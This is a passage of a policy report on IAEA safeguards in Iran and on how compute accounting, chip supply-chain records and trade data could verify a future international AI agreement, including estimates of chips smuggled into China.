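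Iran has declared its new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but the IAEA does not know exactly where it is. Since 1992 the IAEA has asked states to supply design information as soon as they decide to build a facility, under a rule called modified Code 3.1. Iran accepted the rule in 2003 but stopped applying it in February 2021. If it had continued, the IAEA would probably have known about the plant long before the bombing. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the design at the site or elsewhere, such as the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, but it received no access.

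### Why the Additional Protocol matters here

The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared nuclear work until Iran applies the Additional Protocol. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. According to the IAEA (2025), Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021. Since then, Iran has sent no updated declarations and the IAEA has made no complementary access visits.

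Suppose a satellite image shows a new workshop outside Isfahan. Under the Protocol, an analyst could check whether Iran had declared the workshop, and the IAEA could ask to visit if it hadn't. Without the Protocol, the analyst has only an image of the roof. Even if the IAEA examined hundreds of such images and found nothing suspicious, it would know little about whether one of the buildings housed an enrichment plant.

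The problem is worse because the IAEA does not know how many centrifuges Iran has. Since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests them. Enriching uranium to 60% takes almost all the work needed to reach weapon grade, so a fairly small hidden plant could do the rest.

The IAEA could also request special inspections under the comprehensive agreement, but a government that refuses routine inspections of declared plants is unlikely to accept special inspections of undeclared ones.

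### The reports of September and November 2026

Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026, according to a partly condensed Persian text of the Director General's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. The memorandum provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final agreement, but Trump declared it over on 8 July.

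On 9 September the Board asked the Director General to report Iran's non-compliance to the Security Council. It was the first such referral of Iran in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In September and October inspectors checked the nuclear material at the Bushehr nuclear power plant, but Iran let them into no other facility.

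In its report of 13 November, the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the new enrichment plant. Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels, but a senior diplomat said its location and condition were still unknown. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that in October Grossi saw no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed facilities. That observation is useful, but a state that wanted to continue in secret might well use a different site.

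Iran blames the attacks for the lack of monitoring. Its ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In a letter of 3 November, Iran also cited Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear sites. The danger to inspectors is real, and a government under threat of bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal where its surviving equipment is. Iran's argument is weaker for the Tehran research reactor and other facilities that the June 2025 attacks did not affect. It is weaker still for accounting reports, which Iran could send without admitting inspectors, though a report that gave exact locations might also help an attacker.

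The IAEA has not claimed that Iran diverted uranium. Without inspectors, it could document damage, notice traffic and show that Iran was withholding information, which was enough for the Board to act, but it could not establish where the uranium was.

### Can anyone measure how well the method works?

An obvious measure of success would be the detection rate:

detection rate = programmes found ÷ (programmes found + programmes still hidden)

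Nobody knows how many states have significant undeclared work from this period that is still hidden, and the public record would look the same whatever the number. The share of states whose work eventually came to light is 100% if the seven in the table were the only ones, and 50% if there were seven others.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then count how many fish in the next catch are marked. The same reasoning could apply if two groups searched for secret programmes separately. Suppose intelligence services found five programmes and the IAEA found four, including two of those five. The IAEA would have found 40% of the programmes the intelligence services found. If it had also found 40% of all secret programmes, there would be ten in total. The two groups would have found seven of them, leaving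 three hidden.

This calculation doesn't work for real nuclear programmes. The IAEA and intelligence services share leads, so their searches are not independent. They also struggle to detect the same kinds of programme, such as one that imports little and fits inside existing buildings, so the calculation would probably underestimate how much remains hidden. Seven cases would be far too few anyway.

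Time to discovery is easier to measure. Iran began its centrifuge work in 1985, about 17 years before the press conference on Natanz. South Korea's chemical enrichment experiment stayed unreported for more than 20 years. Syria's reactor became known to the public about six years after construction is thought to have begun. These delays probably understate the problem because they leave out anything still secret.

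Parts of the system can also be tested. A laboratory can analyse samples whose composition the test's organiser already knows, and an analyst can search a database in which a colleague has planted invented clues. These tests measure how well the IAEA handles evidence it already has, but not how likely a secret programme is to leave evidence where the IAEA looks.

Deterrence is no easier to observe, because a state with no secret programme may have feared discovery or may never have wanted a bomb. Some of the best evidence that safeguards change behaviour comes from South Korea, where an institute admitted its laser experiments when it could not avoid a declaration and sampling for much longer. That shows the Protocol encouraged a confession, but not that it would have prevented the experiments.

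Critics can point out that intelligence services or dissidents provided the first lead in Iran, Libya and Syria. Defenders can answer that the IAEA is meant to use such leads, and that its own work makes them credible to other governments. A state may have political reasons to accuse its enemy, as the United States did when it supplied documents on an Iraqi uranium purchase that the IAEA showed to be forgeries in 2003. Samples and visits give governments that distrust the accuser better evidence for judging the accusation. This is a strong reply, but it supports the IAEA's ability to investigate suspected violations more than its ability to detect them in the first place.

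Defenders also note that none of the five larger programmes came to light in a state with an Additional Protocol in force. Iraq and North Korea were caught before the Protocol existed, and Libya, Syria and (as of 2002) Iran had not accepted it. Those cases are therefore poor evidence of how well today's system works in states where the Protocol is in force. The Protocol should also make a secret programme slower and more expensive, because a state has to hide research, factories and purchases as well as uranium.

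Turquzabad is a difficult case for this argument. Iran was provisionally applying the Protocol from January 2016, and the warehouse held contaminated equipment or nuclear material until 2018, yet the IAEA took samples there only after Israel's disclosure. In the defenders' favour, the warehouse stored remnants of old work and had few visible signs of it, and the Protocol helped inspectors gain access once they had a reason to ask. In a state with the Protocol, a full programme would probably be much harder to hide than a warehouse, but no one has measured how much harder. Without Israel's disclosure, the IAEA might not have picked out Turquzabad in satellite images.

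## What would take the place of nuclear material and declarations in AI?

An IAEA analyst can check an unfamiliar building at a nuclear site against the map that the state has submitted. An analyst who found a new data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia would have nothing to check it against, because no state has promised other states a list of its data centres. Companies also build them all the time for ordinary business reasons. A satellite image would show that the building exists, but not that anyone had failed to report it.

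The negotiators of an AI agreement would have to create a list of what to track. Choosing was fairly easy for nuclear weapons, and nothing in AI fits the role quite as well as weapon-usable uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that obtaining one of these materials is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also relatively rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

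### Accounting for compute

Compute is the closest candidate to take the place of nuclear material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its proposal on compute after considering electricity, which has too many other uses, and algorithms, which take up so little physical space that a state could easily hide them. The proposal covers only large-scale work, meaning what thousands of high-end AI chips can do in several months.

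Organisations would declare the large clusters of AI chips they own and what they used them for. A declaration of use would include the training data, the code and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. These are a developer's most valuable secrets, so the developer would submit them to secured computers that run agreed tests and release little more than the result. A list of clusters is less sensitive, and Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

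The proposal adapts an IAEA framework and divides verification into two tasks: checking that declared uses of compute follow the rules, and checking that there are no large undeclared uses. These tasks correspond roughly to correctness and completeness in IAEA safeguards.

| Task | What the verifier has to establish | Nearest IAEA practice |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses follow the rules | The developer did the work it declared | Comparing a plant's records with measurements |
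| Declared uses follow the rules | The models, data and code meet the agreed requirements | Checking that material is not enriched beyond the declared level |
| No large undeclared uses | Declared clusters did no other large-scale work | Material accountancy, seals and cameras |
| No large undeclared uses | No large clusters are hidden, in known data centres or elsewhere | State evaluation and complementary access |

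Work on declared clusters could have its own version of material accountancy. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a register of what its chips do. A verifier checks the register and then works out whether enough chip time is left over for a forbidden training run:

unaccounted compute = what the chips could have done − verified declared work

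Suppose a data centre has 20,000 H100-equivalents, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second. Together they can perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the verifier can measure that total only to within 5%, the uncertainty is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP. In a data centre ten times as large, the same percentage error could hide a run ten times as large. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with big nuclear plants, where a small percentage error can amount to a lot of material.

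Open sources, trade data and satellite images would mostly help with the search for hidden clusters, the last row of the table. They reveal little about what a declared cluster is computing. Even for the search, Baker and colleagues class satellite images, open-source information and suppliers' records as supplementary, because a determined state could get round them. Their six main layers of verification are security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Many of the technical devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against a serious opponent.

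The word "supplementary" may understate the value of the outside information. Most of the IAEA's open-source work would be supplementary by the same standard, yet it has led to inspections. A violator will choose the task at which the verifier is worst, just as a state can choose among acquisition paths, so even partial help in finding hidden clusters is valuable. Outside information can also make hiding harder. A state that put a data centre under water to escape satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and the company's staff could disclose the project.

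### Which IAEA tools could someone copy?

Krawec instead started from the IAEA's existing tools, listing 24 that it uses in state evaluation and looking for a counterpart to each in AI model development and in compute. Krawec judged feasibility by technical difficulty, whether one organisation could act alone, who would be willing to take part, and how soon the tool could be ready. The study discusses three tools in detail.

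An open-source database modelled on OSIS gets a high rating. It would collect model announcements, research papers, patents, company disclosures, social media posts and hardware shipping information, and tag each item by country, company, model and hardware type. Independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or developer.

Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. The IAEA has a scheme under which states report more than they must, such as extra trade data. AI developers already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding incident reports, summaries of compute use and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Companies would have to agree to this, though the prospect of stricter laws might persuade them.

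Hardware inventories get a low rating. A data centre operator would give a central authority a confidential, itemised list of its chips, servers, memory, networking equipment and cooling systems. No authority has the power to demand such lists internationally.

These ratings are one researcher's judgement of how easily someone could set up each tool in the near future. They are not based on trials, and they do not measure how many violations a tool would catch. For detecting an undeclared cluster, the tools might well rank in the reverse order, because the inventory would supply the list that analysts need and do not yet have, while the database would only add items to compare with that list.

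The database is still worth building early. If states ever signed an agreement, most existing chips would enter the system through those states' first declarations. Analysts could compare these declarations with records collected years before, when governments had less reason to hide anything. Making the database public, as Krawec proposes, would let outsiders correct it, but would also show a government which of its sites nobody had noticed. The IAEA avoids this problem by keeping OSIS internal.

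### What developers already have to report

Some laws already require AI developers to report their largest models. Scher and Thiergart mention two measures, the EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order, that use the size of a training run as a rough guide to risk. The table also lists California's 2025 law and the voluntary system cards.

| Reporting duty | What it covers | What it leaves out |
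|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP in training | Models that nobody places on the EU market; a list of the developer's chips and data centres |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must publish information when they release one and report serious safety incidents; the largest must also send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Chips and data centres; any routine check of how much compute a developer used |
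| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in January 2025) | Companies had to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and the location and power of very large clusters | Clusters below 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed |
| System cards (voluntary) | Whatever the developer chooses to publish about a model | Whatever it chooses not to publish |

The revoked order came closest to what Baker and colleagues want, because it covered companies that owned large clusters as well as those that trained large models. But it required companies to report to their own government, and a government that wanted to run a secret programme would be unlikely to share those reports with other countries.

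Analysts could still compare these reports with what is known about a company's data centres. At the rate assumed above, 10,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. If a company notified the EU of a model that needed 10^26 FLOP, but the available evidence suggested that its data centres could not have done that much computation, an analyst could ask where the training took place. The company might have rented chips from a cloud provider.

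### Where would an AI acquisition path end?

The IAEA's acquisition paths end at material for a weapon, but AI has no agreed end point. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) objected that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. The objection is partly about politics, but the lack of an established path is also a problem for anyone listing steps to watch.

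Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raise another difficulty in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that even one old-fashioned nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. They accept that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might be an exception, but consider it unproven.

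Drafters of agreements usually substitute a number of computing operations for nuclear material. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on training compute. The lowest ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would also monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 H100s. The highest is 10^27 FLOP. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, a state would reach the lowest ceiling in about three days and the highest in nearly eight years. Because the ceilings differ so much, analysts can't know what to look for until negotiators choose one.

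#### A sketch of a physical model

Once a threshold is chosen, analysts could draw up an AI version of the IAEA's physical model. The table below is an original sketch of one for a large secret training run, and its grades are untested judgements. Most of the concealment methods come from *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), but those for data and training runs are additions.

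| | Strong indicator | Weak indicator | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Delivery to one site of thousands of AI chips and the fast networking that links them for training | More imports under a customs code that covers many computer parts | Make its own chips or use older ones |
| Power | Meter readings at the chips that match the pattern of a training run | A steady load of 10 megawatts, day and night | Put the data centre inside a power plant |
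| Buildings | Photographs or plans of halls full of AI servers | A large new building with cooling equipment | Build underground, or pump the heat into a lake |
| Staff | An engineer's first-hand account of the run | Job advertisements for machine-learning engineers | Keep the team small and closely watched |
| Data | A contract for a huge set of custom training examples, with a secret programme as the buyer | Heavy automated copying of websites | Reuse data gathered for a permitted model |
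| Money | Invoices for thousands of AI chips in a state laboratory's accounts | A large budget for scientific computing | Pay through shell companies |
| Training runs | Leaked logs, or saved copies of the half-trained model | A paper on training one model across several sites | Erase the logs and use the model only internally |

As in the nuclear case, an outsider would usually have to combine weak indicators. Koopmanschap and Barten note, for example, that a steady electrical load could also come from a cryptocurrency mine, a smelter or a chemical works.

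The grades also mean less than they do for nuclear work. If a state has declared no enrichment, good evidence of a centrifuge plant is good evidence of a violation, but a large AI cluster may be legal. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. If an agreement required states to declare the ones that held AI chips, analysts could cross those off and concentrate on the rest. Without declarations, they would have to find out what all of them were for.

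Staff may be a better source of leads in AI than in some nuclear cases, because more people may work on a project. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' own papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. About fourteen scientists took part in South Korea's laser enrichment experiments. If each person who knows of a secret project has an independent 0.2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 3% with fourteen people and about 45% with 300.

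That comparison makes the verifier's job look a little easier than it would be. Many of the people on such lists would not know that a run broke an agreement, and a government could vet and watch the ones who did. AI systems are also taking over more of the engineering, so future projects may need fewer people. Baker and colleagues expect that projects will still need some, including managers and the workers who build and maintain data centres.

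### Traces, copies and ordinary chips

Even with declarations and a list of indicators, inspectors would lack some of the evidence that makes nuclear safeguards convincing. Uranium particles remained at Turquzabad after Iran removed the containers. A training run leaves no comparable residue, and its operators can erase the records. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the IAEA's strength depends on physical evidence, such as centrifuges inspectors can count and isotopes they can measure, and that AI capabilities offer no equivalent.

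This is true of capabilities but less so of hardware, since inspectors could count chips too. Developers could also preserve evidence of a declared training run by saving copies of the model at regular intervals. A verifier would then choose some intervals at random, repeat the training from one saved copy to the next, and see whether the results match. If a developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 of them would give about a 92% chance of including at least one false one. The verifier would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The method also does not detect undeclared runs. If a state trained a model in a hidden data centre and deleted the logs, inspectors who arrived a year later might find the chips but no evidence of the training.

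Copying is harder to deal with because it leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal it as it would reveal the theft of 8 kg of plutonium. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Horowitz and Kahn add that companies often have commercial reasons to distribute their models widely.

Compute accounting can therefore help show who trained a model, but not who has a copy. A state that steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, skips every step from buying chips to training. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing the weights so that they cannot leave a data centre, then monitoring that data centre closely. Large-scale use of a copied model would also take many chips, so it might still be verifiable, but there is no good way to verify small-scale use of a published model.

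Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?* summarises another argument from critics, that private companies play a dominant role in AI. But the IAEA already inspects privately owned nuclear plants, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that governments have often monitored private commercial facilities continuously. An AI agreement would still need to impose firmer duties on private research than the Additional Protocol does. It would also have to deal with companies that break the rules on their own. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report any violation they find, so that a failure to report would suggest complicity.

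Horowitz and Kahn stress most that AI has no input that a few countries can keep from everyone else, as they can with enriched uranium. Advanced chips come closest, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them with machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, and Chinese manufacturers may eventually catch up.

This is a strong argument against relying on export controls to stop AI from spreading. It is a weaker argument against verification, because the IAEA spends most of its effort on states that lawfully possess nuclear material. A verifier needs to know where the chips are and how they are being used, whoever owns them. Smuggling and unreported domestic production matter because they make the number of chips in a country uncertain.

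Another problem is that the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one. Scher and Thiergart see promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips. Chips training a model together must constantly exchange large updates to its weights, while a group answering questions mostly needs to receive and send text. Inspectors could, for example, allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips and only very slow ones to the outside. The group could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to install and check the limits, but would not need to see the developer's code.

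### A requirement that keeps falling

A bomb needs roughly as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, but the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls as researchers find better algorithms. If, for illustration, it fell to a third of its previous level every year, a model that takes 10,000 H100-equivalents 90 days to train this year would need about 3,300 to train in the same time next year, and about 120 after four years. Newer chips would also pack those H100-equivalents into fewer machines. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

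Nuclear verification has had a milder version of this problem. A centrifuge plant needs far less electricity than Iraq's calutrons did and is harder to find. But the amount of enriched uranium needed for a bomb did not fall, so inspectors still had a fairly stable quantity to account for.

An AI agreement could lower its threshold as algorithms improved, but each reduction would cover more data centres and more owners. Baker and colleagues doubt that verification could hold back any particular capability indefinitely. They would use it to monitor the most capable models, so that governments had time to prepare defences before others could build models with the same capabilities. This aim is more realistic, because developers have kept using more chips for their newest models even as older capabilities became cheaper. If governments needed more time, they could also restrict chip production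 or costly experiments with new algorithms, but this would place a considerable burden on everyone who uses the chips or algorithms.

Developers can also spread one training run over several smaller data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, so inspectors could not safely ignore such sites.

In Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis, these trends would first weaken the search for hidden data centres, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Tracking chips from the factory would hold up better, since it follows every chip regardless of how many a violation requires. It would miss chips that disappeared before tracking began, and a lower threshold would make even a small number of missing chips important.

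## Could trade and production records expose a hidden stock of AI chips?

A state that wants a secret stock of AI chips has few places to get them. Frontier developers use accelerators, which are chips designed for the calculations that AI models need. Very few companies have the machines and skills to make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point to four bottlenecks.

| Stage | What it does | Who can supply it |
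|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Print the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML alone |
| Advanced logic | Does the calculations | TSMC, for almost all of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | Feeds data to the logic at high speed | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Advanced packaging | Joins logic and memory into one accelerator | Mostly TSMC; nobody else matches its scale and yield |

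A verifier with access to the books of these five companies could estimate how many accelerators the world has made. Nuclear trade analysts have a harder task, because many manufacturers make pressure transducers and machine tools, mostly for ordinary customers. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because the supply chain is so narrow.

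The five companies are based in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States. China would have to rely on records kept by the United States and its partners, both to check American declarations and to defend its own. It would probably want its own inspectors in the factories before it accepted those records.

### A balance for chips

With those numbers, a verifier could draw up a balance for each state, much as the IAEA does for nuclear material:

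unaccounted chips = produced + imported − exported − retired − declared

Suppose a state has made 100,000 accelerators, imported 1,000,000, exported 50,000 and scrapped 150,000. It should have 900,000. If it declares 860,000, then 40,000 are unaccounted for. But an error of 5% in the import figure is 50,000 chips, which may explain the whole gap. The state might also have lied about scrapping 150,000 chips, so a verifier would want to see old chips destroyed, or at least to inspect the scrap.

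Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because a manufacturer can count them exactly, whereas measurements of plutonium in solution always have a small error. Today's chip figures contain errors because outsiders have to estimate numbers that the manufacturers know.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the world's stock at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Their figures come from *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

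These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's 5 million H100-equivalents at roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The Chinese figure also matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's legally acquired compute in H100-equivalents. An inspector would have to count physical chips, and their number could be quite different.

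Koopmanschap and Barten expect that someone could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound holds only if the total of 20.2 million is right. If the total were too low by 5%, it would miss another 1.01 million, enough for ten clusters of 100,000, even if someone traced every chip in the estimate. At the rate assumed earlier, a million H100-equivalents could in theory perform 10^27 FLOP, the highest ceiling in any of the proposals, in 29 days.

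An error of 5% may also be optimistic. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have a 90% confidence interval whose top is about twice its bottom. Errors for different companies partly cancel when the estimates are added together, but the total error is probably still above 5%. Epoch AI is most confident in its estimates for Nvidia. It divides Nvidia's revenue from AI hardware by estimated prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell processors (its two most recent generations at the time) by October 2025.

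Another check compares reported chip production with the inputs used to make the chips. Epoch AI also estimates how much high-bandwidth memory, packaging and logic wafer supply each chip designer used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Suppose the memory makers had sold enough for 1.1 million accelerators and the designers reported making a million. Faulty units might explain the difference, but so might 100,000 unreported accelerators. A verifier with access to the companies' real accounts could do this calculation far more accurately than Epoch AI can from outside.

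The stock is also growing so fast that the delay between sale and installation alone produces large gaps between the two counts. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at that rate, about 7% of it was sold in the past month. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, and the chips may take weeks or months more to reach a data centre and enter use. A verifier who compared sales with installed chips on the same day would find millions missing even if none were hidden. The figure of 20.2 million is also out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of the accelerators it helps make for Google.

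#### Owners and locations

Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is, since American cloud companies, for example, often build data centres abroad. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covered only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, or about 3 million. For more than 12 million others, it knew the owner but had not matched the chips to a building. A verifier could at least ask the owners, since a company such as Amazon presumably knows where its servers are.

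Customs records help show which countries AI chips end up in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate, based on these records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. In the ownership figures, Chinese companies' share was only about 5.5%. Smuggled chips, which the ownership figures leave out, may explain part of the difference, though the two estimates also cover different periods.

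### Customs codes and prices

An analyst tracking AI hardware through customs has to choose among several HS codes, because an accelerator can cross a border as a bare chip, on a circuit board or inside a server.

| HS code | What it covers | Use for tracking AI hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Stands in for AI chips; world imports were $304 billion in 2023 |
| 8473.30 | Computer parts and accessories | Includes boards with graphics processors (GPUs), the type of accelerator Nvidia makes |
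| 8471.80 | Other data-processing machines | Stands in for servers; world imports were $35 billion in 2023 |

OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses the first and third codes, and *GPU Market* (2024), a commercial report, uses the second. A longer US code, 8473.30.1180, comes closer to covering only GPUs, but many countries publish trade data only at the six-digit level. According to World Trade Atlas, codes like these cannot separate AI accelerators from ordinary processors and PCs.

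The price method used for pressure transducers should work better here, because AI hardware is so expensive. Reported sales of Nvidia's accelerators imply prices of $25,000 to $50,000 each, with black-market prices at the upper end, and many AI servers contain eight. In June 2026 Malaysian customs intercepted 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport, according to OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). That is about $180,000 a server, whereas an ordinary server might cost $10,000.

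Suppose an analyst flags every monthly trade flow in which the average server costs more than $50,000. If AI servers cost $200,000 and ordinary ones $10,000, the filter catches any flow in which more than about a fifth of the servers are AI servers. A flow of only ordinary servers would average $10,000, so it could not trigger this filter by mistake, whereas a mixture of ordinary goods could trigger the transducer filter.

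The filter would still pick up mainframes, large storage systems and other expensive computers along with AI servers. It would not separate legal sales from illegal ones, or older accelerators from new ones at a similar price. A rack of dozens of accelerators might also appear as a single very expensive machine, so the analyst would count far too few.

False customs forms are a problem here too. The exporters of the 72 servers declared them as computer components. If they had given the true value, $13 million for 72 components would have looked very odd. If they had also falsified the price, customs officers would have had to open the boxes to discover the servers.

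Analysts can also look for sudden growth in a region's GPU imports. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing these imports with what the region's declared data centres need. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year before and $3.4 million the year before that, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If these were all AI servers at $200,000 each, the March total would be over 9,000 servers. But Malaysia was building data centres, and buyers were hurrying to import before a new American rule took effect. Without a list of declared data centres, nobody could say how much of the increase was left unexplained.

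### What the records have shown about smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers break American rules rather than an international agreement, but like anyone violating such an agreement, they want to keep chips out of the records. Smuggling is therefore the best available test of whether trade and production records can expose hidden chips.

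The most useful customs evidence comes from comparing two countries' records of the same trade. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, because selling these chips is legal inside China, so importers there have little reason to hide them, whereas an exporter in Malaysia might be breaking the law. At $30,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for roughly 100,000 accelerators.

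Trade figures can also disagree for other reasons. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes part of a similar gap between American and Chinese figures to under-reporting of American imports. Some of the servers from Malaysia may also have been ordinary. The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not identify a buyer or prove that any particular chip was smuggled.

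A case in Singapore and Malaysia comes close to a real chip balance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or on their way to a site. Epoch AI's model allows that none of them were smuggled. The reporters could make this comparison only because Nvidia had counted its customer's machines.

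FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, describes the largest court case so far, a US indictment unsealed in March 2026 against three people connected with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that they conspired to illicitly ship $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that prosecutors explicitly state in the indictment only that $510 million of servers reached China, though they also allege that most of what a front company ordered at the defendants' direction went there.

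Researchers working from public records have found much less. C4ADS (2026), the group that traced suppliers to Pakistan's nuclear programme, identified 50 shipments diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, around half a percent of the value in the Super Micro case. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies.

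C4ADS also searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The buyers paid $1.7 million for the chips, which they had bundled into much larger contracts. Fifty-six chips would make a very small cluster, but these records identify the final buyer, which customs statistics never do. As with India's nuclear tenders, the method works only for buyers who publish what they want to buy.

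#### How many chips did smugglers move?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's total AI compute, and the upper figure would be most of it.

Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the number of chips alleged to have left legitimate supply chains, which is almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI lowers this total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling, and gets about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each sells, which gives about 700,000.

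The first result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI estimates at between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%. If 130,000 of the alleged chips reached China, the total number smuggled would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at a rate of 10%. Epoch AI chose its median partly by looking at tax evasion and corporate fraud. That is a reasonable basis for a guess, but chip smuggling may be much easier or harder to detect than tax evasion.

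Other estimates are broadly similar. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 (CNAS 2025). An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk built on CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used much of CNAS's method for the grey market, so the agreement between the three is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

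Smuggling on this scale is evidence both for and against chip accounting. Even the low estimate is enough for almost three clusters of 100,000 chips, all of which got past US export controls. But nobody kept a full register of chips at the time. Most of the missing chips were first sold lawfully, so a register would at least have shown their last recorded holder.

### What suppliers could report

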